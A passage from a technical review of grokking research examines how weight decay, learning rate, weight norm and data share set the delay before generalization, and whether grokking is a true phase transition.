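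The time to generalize was nearly linear in 1/λ for λ between 0.1 and 1 (R² = 0.97). Reducing λ tenfold lengthened it only sixfold, which the paper attributes to changes in the norms. But those changes would lower the expected increase only from tenfold to about 8.5-fold, and the paper's figures imply that the delay after memorization grew about twelvefold. The sixfold figure is lower mostly because the time to generalize includes the time needed to memorize.

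The networks did not generalize with weight decay of λ = 0.01 or below, but these runs lasted only 15,000 steps. Extrapolating from λ = 0.1 suggests that generalization would take about 127,000 steps at λ = 0.01, so the failures don't show that weight decay was too weak. At λ = 2, only three of ten networks generalized, after about 44,000 steps on average, and none did at λ = 5.

The learning-rate test is weaker evidence for the law than the R² of 0.92 suggests. When η fell by a factor of 20, the mean time rose from 840 to about 100,000 steps, a factor of 119. On the parity task, the norm rose after memorization and there was no delay, as the theory requires.

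### Predicting held-out runs

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, use a similar formula but replace V_post with a threshold V* at which generalization begins:

delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ)

If weight decay acted alone, V would shrink at a rate of 2ηλ and κ would be 1. Fits to runs at one setting of η, λ and the modulus p instead gave κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501. Networks at that setting typically memorized with a weight norm of 109. With the fitted values, the formula predicts that such a network will generalize about 3,100 steps after memorizing. With κ = 1, it would predict only about 780 steps.

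They held the two constants fixed and predicted other runs from V_mem:

| Held-out runs | Number | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| Other values of η and λ | 26 | 17.7% |
| Also a network without attention | 34 | 18.0% |
| Also other moduli | 46 | 23.3% |

Delays in the first group varied by a factor of 41. Repeated runs at the same setting differed by about 20%, so the first error is close to the lowest one could expect. At p = 53, however, the error was 67%. These are calibrated predictions for similar tasks. The fitted κ ranged from about 0.18 to 0.37 across architectures, and no one has yet derived it from theory.

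The constants also transfer poorly to the group's earlier experiments, which used a similar transformer but more training data and smaller batches. For the weight-decay sweep on addition modulo 97, the constants predict delays of about 33,000 steps at λ = 0.1 and about 100 at λ = 1, but the measured delays were about 12,000 and 1,000.

Under AdamW, V decays at 1.41ηλ in the first paper and about 0.48ηλ in the second. Most of the difference probably comes from the curves they fitted. The first allowed V to level off above zero, whereas the second fitted a pure exponential, which underestimates the rate when the norm levels off. When the fit includes a floor, the second paper's rates range from about 0.6ηλ to 1.7ηλ. The first paper interprets its rate as a speed-up over ηλ, but V is a squared norm, so weight decay alone would shrink it at 2ηλ, which is faster than either paper's rate.

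Truong and colleagues also intervened after memorization. They froze the norm in three networks and removed weight decay from three more, and none of the six generalized within 30,000 steps. Three unmodified networks generalized within about 4,000 steps. They conclude that a falling norm is necessary under AdamW. The weight vector turned by about 12 degrees in the networks that failed to generalize, and by about 47 degrees in the others by the time they generalized.

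### Holding the norm fixed

A longer experiment contradicts the conclusion that a frozen norm prevents grokking. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on addition modulo 59 without constraining the weight norm. These networks generalized when their norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the training but rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. They ran 16 networks at each multiple and recorded the median time to 90% test accuracy.

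| Held norm, relative to free training | Two-layer network, η = 0.001 | Two-layer network, η = 0.008 | Transformer without layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 | 73,966 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 | not tested |

The networks generalized at every relative norm ρ in the table, although a few runs at ρ = 1.30 had not finished after 30,000 steps. For the two-layer network, the time to generalize grew roughly as e^(7.6ρ) up to ρ = 1.25, and more slowly beyond that. Across four moduli, a shared exponent of about 7.5 fitted the times well. The transformer's exponent was about 15. These exponents are empirical fits that no theory predicts.

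In the earlier intervention, the frozen norm was about 2.2 times the threshold, far above any value in this experiment. The limit of 30,000 steps may therefore have been too short to tell a very long delay from permanent failure.

In the control at ρ = 1, networks generalized at about the normal time, which suggests that the rescaling itself does not cause the delay. Rescaling the weights only once also had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. The effect of a high norm also depends on the architecture. In a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales the internal signals, holding the norm of any one group of weights high delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two.

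This experiment does not rule out the ridge regression mechanism, because the random part of the weights can shrink while the useful part grows, even when the total norm is fixed. The steep dependence on the norm also fits Kumar and colleagues' account, in which large weights keep training lazy, but the experiment did not measure how much the features changed.

A single threshold V* is only an approximation in these runs. In free training, the norm at generalization varied by 1 to 2% with the amount of data, but it rose from 49 to 63 when λ fell from 3 to 0.3. Raising η eightfold at a fixed norm shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, so the 1/η dependence in the table of solvable models did not hold.

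### Why one scaling fits several mechanisms

Work from outside this group, including Kim's experiments and the 7,560 networks of Pracher and colleagues, supports the scaling with 1/(ηλ). But this scaling follows from almost any theory in which weight decay drives the change after memorization. In the slow flow of Boursier and colleagues, the weights depend on the number of steps t only through the product ηλt. If generalization occurs when this product reaches 3, for example, it takes 3/(ηλ) steps. The scaling therefore doesn't show whether the critical change is a smaller random component or a better feature.

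Kumar and colleagues reach the same conclusion by considering feature learning. They cite a proof by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that weight decay changes the NTK at a rate proportional to λ. If a network has to leave lazy training before it can generalize, and weight decay causes it to leave, the delay should again be proportional to 1/λ. They note that Nanda and colleagues' transformer generalized about ten times sooner when λ was ten times larger.

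We also can't tell from the logarithm whether a model's features change during training. Ridge regression keeps its features fixed and the diagonal network does not, but in both the delay grows as ln(s)/(ηλ) for large initial weights.

Very weak weight decay would be a better test, because under the fixed-feature ridge law the delay grows without limit as λ approaches 0. In the network for addition modulo 23, the delay is finite even at λ = 0, so the 1/(ηλ) scaling must fail when λ is small enough.

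## Where the boundaries lie and how sharp they are

A network that has not generalized when training stops may need more training, or it may never generalize. The solvable models can tell these cases apart because they give the outcome of unlimited training.

### The predicted boundaries

| Model | Prompt generalization | Delay | No generalization | Exact at finite size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering of embeddings, p = 10 | most pairs in the training set | just above about 40% of pairs | training set leaves some disorder free | yes for a given training set; 40% is typical of random ones |
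| Linear regression, λ = 0 | γ near 0 | γ just below 1 | γ above 1 | boundary yes, length of delay no |
| Ridge regression, γ above 1 | moderate λ | small λ | λ = 0 | yes, as bounds |
| Logistic regression with strong noise | γ well below ½ | γ just below ½ | γ above ½ | no |
| Two-layer network, quadratic teacher | about d² examples or more | between about d and d² | fewer than about d | no, orders of magnitude only |
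| Weak core feature, γ below 1 | large ε | small ε and small λ | λ above ε(1−γ)/(1 + z√(γ/(1−γ))) | final state yes, this formula no |

In linear regression, the boundary at γ = 1 is exact at any size, but the delay there is infinite only in the limit of infinite size. A finite sample with n = d almost surely has a smallest eigenvalue above zero, so the delay is long but finite.

The threshold in logistic regression is sharp only in the infinite limit. With 100 examples, Wendel's probability that noise alone can separate the classes rises from 16% at γ = 0.45 to 84% at γ = 0.55. With 40,000 examples, the same rise occurs between 0.4975 and 0.5025, so the width of the boundary shrinks as 1/√n.

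For the quadratic teacher, the range of sample sizes that can produce a delay instead widens with d, because its upper end grows d times as fast as its lower end. Montanari and Wang's threshold of about six examples per dimension gives a sharp lower edge for one such network, but only in the limit of large n and d.

For a weak core feature, the boundary depends on the target accuracy. In the formula, z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to this target, or 1.645 for 95%. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit on λ is 0.00028 for a target of 80%, 0.00017 for 95% and 0.00013 for 99%. The core coefficient falls to zero only at λ = 0.001. Gning and Dohmatob also show that the waiting time grows without bound as λ approaches the threshold from below, so there is no gap between delay and failure.

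### Three meanings of "transition"

Researchers use "transition" to mean a late jump in accuracy, a change in the outcome of training from one setting to another, or a phase transition in the thermodynamic sense.

We can see a jump in accuracy in a single run. We also need a quantity without a threshold, such as the test loss, to show that the network itself changed abruptly. To establish a boundary between outcomes, we need to repeat the runs with different initial weights and training samples, and train long enough that a longer run would not move the boundary.

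A thermodynamic phase transition exists only in the limit of infinite system size. Physicists look for one using finite-size scaling, in which they enlarge the system while keeping its other properties fixed and measure how an order parameter and its fluctuations change. They can also look for hysteresis, where the transition happens at a different point when the control parameter is rising than when it is falling. Changing the parameter too fast can also produce hysteresis, so the test has to include slower sweeps.

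| Measurement near the boundary | First-order transition | Continuous transition | Smooth crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order parameter in larger systems | approaches a jump | steepens without a jump | keeps a finite slope |
| Distribution of states | two separate peaks | one broad peak | one peak |
| Fluctuations, multiplied by system size | grow in proportion to size | grow as a smaller power of size | level off |
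| Slow sweeps up and down | a loop that is harder to close in larger systems | no lasting loop | no lasting loop |

### How steeply accuracy rises

Miller and colleagues also use their fitted accuracy curves to measure how steep a jump is. Each curve has the form a·erf(s(t − t*)) + b, where t* is the midpoint and s sets the steepness. They define absolute sharpness as the largest slope of the test accuracy, and relative sharpness as s for the test curve divided by s for the training curve.

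They applied both measures to the linear model of Levi and colleagues, with η = 0.01 and an error threshold of ε = 10⁻¹⁰, strict enough that training accuracy also rose late. Both measures fell as the delay grew relative to the training time. They saw the same in a two-layer network learning the parity of a few bits, where adding random bits to the input lengthened the delay. They suggest that a slow complexity penalty controls the later, gentler rises in that network, but note that this cannot explain the linear model, which has no penalty.

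The linear result follows from the loss. Late in training, the logarithm of the test loss falls at a rate of 4η(1−√γ)², and at the midpoint, test accuracy rises at about 0.21 times that rate. Increasing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore lengthens the delay and makes the rise about 100 times slower. On a logarithmic time axis, which many plots of grokking use, the rises for the two values of γ look about equally steep.

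The plots use values of γ from 1.003 to 1.1, a range in which the linear student never generalizes perfectly. The late-time formula still gives a curve in this range because it omits the part of the test loss that never decays. The trend should nevertheless hold for γ just below 1.

### Boundaries in weight decay and data

In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Kataria ran each of 384 combinations of width, training share, learning rate and weight decay (λ) once, for up to 150,000 steps. Fewer than 60% of the networks generalized at λ = 0.1, while nearly all did at λ = 1 and above. Kataria conjectures that memorization is stable below a critical λ of about 1.

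The limit on training time could also produce this boundary. Many networks generalized below λ = 1, and the fitted time to generalize grows smoothly as λ falls, in proportion to λ^(−0.64). When Kataria repeated a configuration near the boundary, chance could decide whether a network generalized before the limit. The sweep used only four values of λ, each about three times the last, which is too coarse to show how sharp the boundary is.

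Two other sweeps also leave it unclear whether the boundary at small λ would remain with longer training. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) calls weight decay a "phase parameter". In its experiments, halving λ from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubled the time to generalize, and networks without weight decay never generalized. Ridge regression shows the same pattern, yet it has no boundary at any positive λ. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), every run with weight decay up to 0.003 generalized, while runs without it did not generalize within the training budget. At λ = 0.01, the networks failed to fit even their training data. Longer training is less likely to remove this upper boundary, because strong weight decay changes the minimum that training approaches.

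In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) varied the amount of training data, training 16 transformers on each of three shares of the addition table modulo 113. None generalized with 25% of the pairs, 11 did with 30%, and all 16 did with 40%. Each share used a different random split, so the results may also depend on which pairs were included. The five runs that failed at 30% also reached the limit of 40,000 epochs.

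Opus and Lu tried to test whether the similarity between independently trained networks changes when they grok, as it might in a disordered magnet. They reached no conclusion because their procedure for matching neurons reordered the weights but not the biases, which changed what the networks computed.

### Is there a barrier?

In the first-order theory of Rubin and colleagues, a free-energy barrier separates unspecialised from specialised neurons. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), Zhang, Shang and colleagues looked for a barrier between memorising and generalising networks. They estimated entropy, here the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that give a certain training loss and test accuracy. Their sampling method avoids getting stuck in common states by pushing the weights away from combinations of loss and accuracy already visited.

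One study sampled one-layer transformers on three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, using half of each table for training. Mapping the entropy for addition took 60 million updates, or about 6,000 GPU-hours. For x + y and x² + y, the study found no dip in entropy between memorizing and generalizing states at the same low training loss, and the test accuracy with the highest entropy changed continuously with the training loss. For x³ + xy² + y, which the network could not learn, the highest-entropy states did not generalize either.

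Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition and compare it to the formation of glass. A liquid that cools too fast freezes into a disordered state and then settles very slowly. In their account, training lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a memorizing state, where small gradients slow further progress. When they held the weight norm at 30, which largely removed grokking, training stayed close to the highest-entropy curve.

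They also built an optimizer from their sampling method. It largely removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, without limiting the weight norm, which rose to about 175. But the network still took about 2,000 steps to generalize, as it did with the standard optimizer AdamW, so the delay must have shrunk mostly because the network fitted its training data later.

The entropy maps are good evidence against a barrier visible in training loss and test accuracy, but they cannot rule out one in the full space of weights, where narrow passages may connect large regions with the same loss and accuracy. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) also notes that the entropy analysis does not directly describe the dynamics.

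The continuous curve is weaker evidence, because a first-order transition could also look continuous here. Training loss in these maps corresponds to energy, and as melting ice absorbs energy, the share of liquid rises continuously even though melting is a first-order transition in temperature. The study also used only one modulus, so it cannot show whether the change steepens with size.

*How to explain grokking* (2024) argues that the delay is the time needed to cross an entropy barrier. In this account, more training data reduces the entropy of the initial state, which lowers the barrier and shortens the delay. Experiments do show a shorter delay with more data, but the embedding theory and linear regression also predict this, and neither has a barrier.

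### Hysteresis

The barrier in the three-layer linear network of Ersoy and Wiesner produces hysteresis. For a feature of strength 0.8, their equations have a state in which the network has learned the feature only when λ is at most 0.351. Raising λ past that value removes the feature, and without noise, lowering λ again doesn't restore it. In one run, a network that had lost both of its features took more than 7,000 epochs to recover the first and more than 10,000 in total to recover both.

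These runs show that a network's history can cause a long delay. They don't establish a thermodynamic transition, because the network had only 170 weights and Ersoy and Wiesner did not test larger ones.

Half of a hysteresis test has been done for modular arithmetic. Varma and colleagues found that a network that has generalized can return to memorization if training continues on a smaller dataset, and Tian derives the same effect from the data boundary. The other half would be to add the data back gradually and see whether the network recovers at the same share of the data at which it failed. If it recovers at a clearly larger share, even when the data are added back very slowly, that would favor a first-order transition.

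### Tests at several sizes

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, treated the modulus p as the system size. They trained the same two-layer transformer on addition modulo p for 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A second sweep covered six primes from 149 to 397, with training fractions from 36% to 46%. Their order parameter m compares, on a logarithmic scale, the variance of the hidden representation along its five leading directions with the variance along the rest, so it is large when a few directions dominate.

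They first calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the brackets are averages over seeds. At a phase transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same training share. They crossed near 39% in the first sweep and 42% in the second. A smooth crossover should also make the largest variance between seeds level off as p grows. A power law fitted the variance better than a curve that levels off, by 11.4 and 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, which compares the quality of fits. If each prime contributed one data point, its squared error was about 2.4 times smaller in the first sweep and 16 times smaller in the second.

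This counts against a smooth crossover, but the largest prime is less than eight times the smallest, and the variance could still level off beyond that range. The shared crossing is also hard to reconcile with Tian's experiments, where the share of the table needed fell roughly as (log p)/p and so would more than halve between p = 149 and p = 397. Architecture may explain the difference, or the 40,000-step limit may have hidden a falling boundary. With 40% of the table used for training, that limit allows about 2,300 passes through the data at p = 149 and about 325 at p = 397.

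The evidence on the order of the transition is mixed, and Bi and colleagues leave the question unresolved. U became negative for the two largest primes, which can happen when networks split into two groups but also when there are a few outliers. For example, if 2 of 50 networks had the same high m and the others had m = 0, U would be about −7. The distributions of m had only one peak.

In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead treat training time as the control setting, with the epoch as an inverse temperature and the squared weight norm as the order parameter. They trained 30 two-layer networks on addition modulo 97 with λ = 15. They then merged neighbouring neurons into blocks, as physicists merge neighbouring spins, and derived five critical exponents from how the couplings between neurons changed. The exponents agreed with direct fits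 to within 10%.

The test across sizes measured the time at which networks reached 50% test accuracy. Over seven moduli p, the spread of this time between runs, relative to its mean, fell as p^(−0.71). The time of generalization therefore becomes more predictable in larger tasks. This does not show that generalization becomes more abrupt, because a gradual rise that was identical in every run would have no spread.

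If grokking required a random escape over a single barrier, the spread of waiting times would be about as large as their mean. All 30 networks reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, which practically rules out such an escape in this setting. It remains possible in other settings, such as Opus and Lu's training on 40% of the table, where 16 networks finished between epochs 4,372 and 26,838.

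The clearest sign of coexisting states is still the mixture of specialised and unspecialised neurons that Rubin and colleagues found in networks trained with noise. Bi and colleagues assign one value to each network, so if every network contained a similar mixture of neurons, the distribution of those values would have a single peak even at a first-order transition. Measuring individual neurons in their transformers as p grows would test this possibility.
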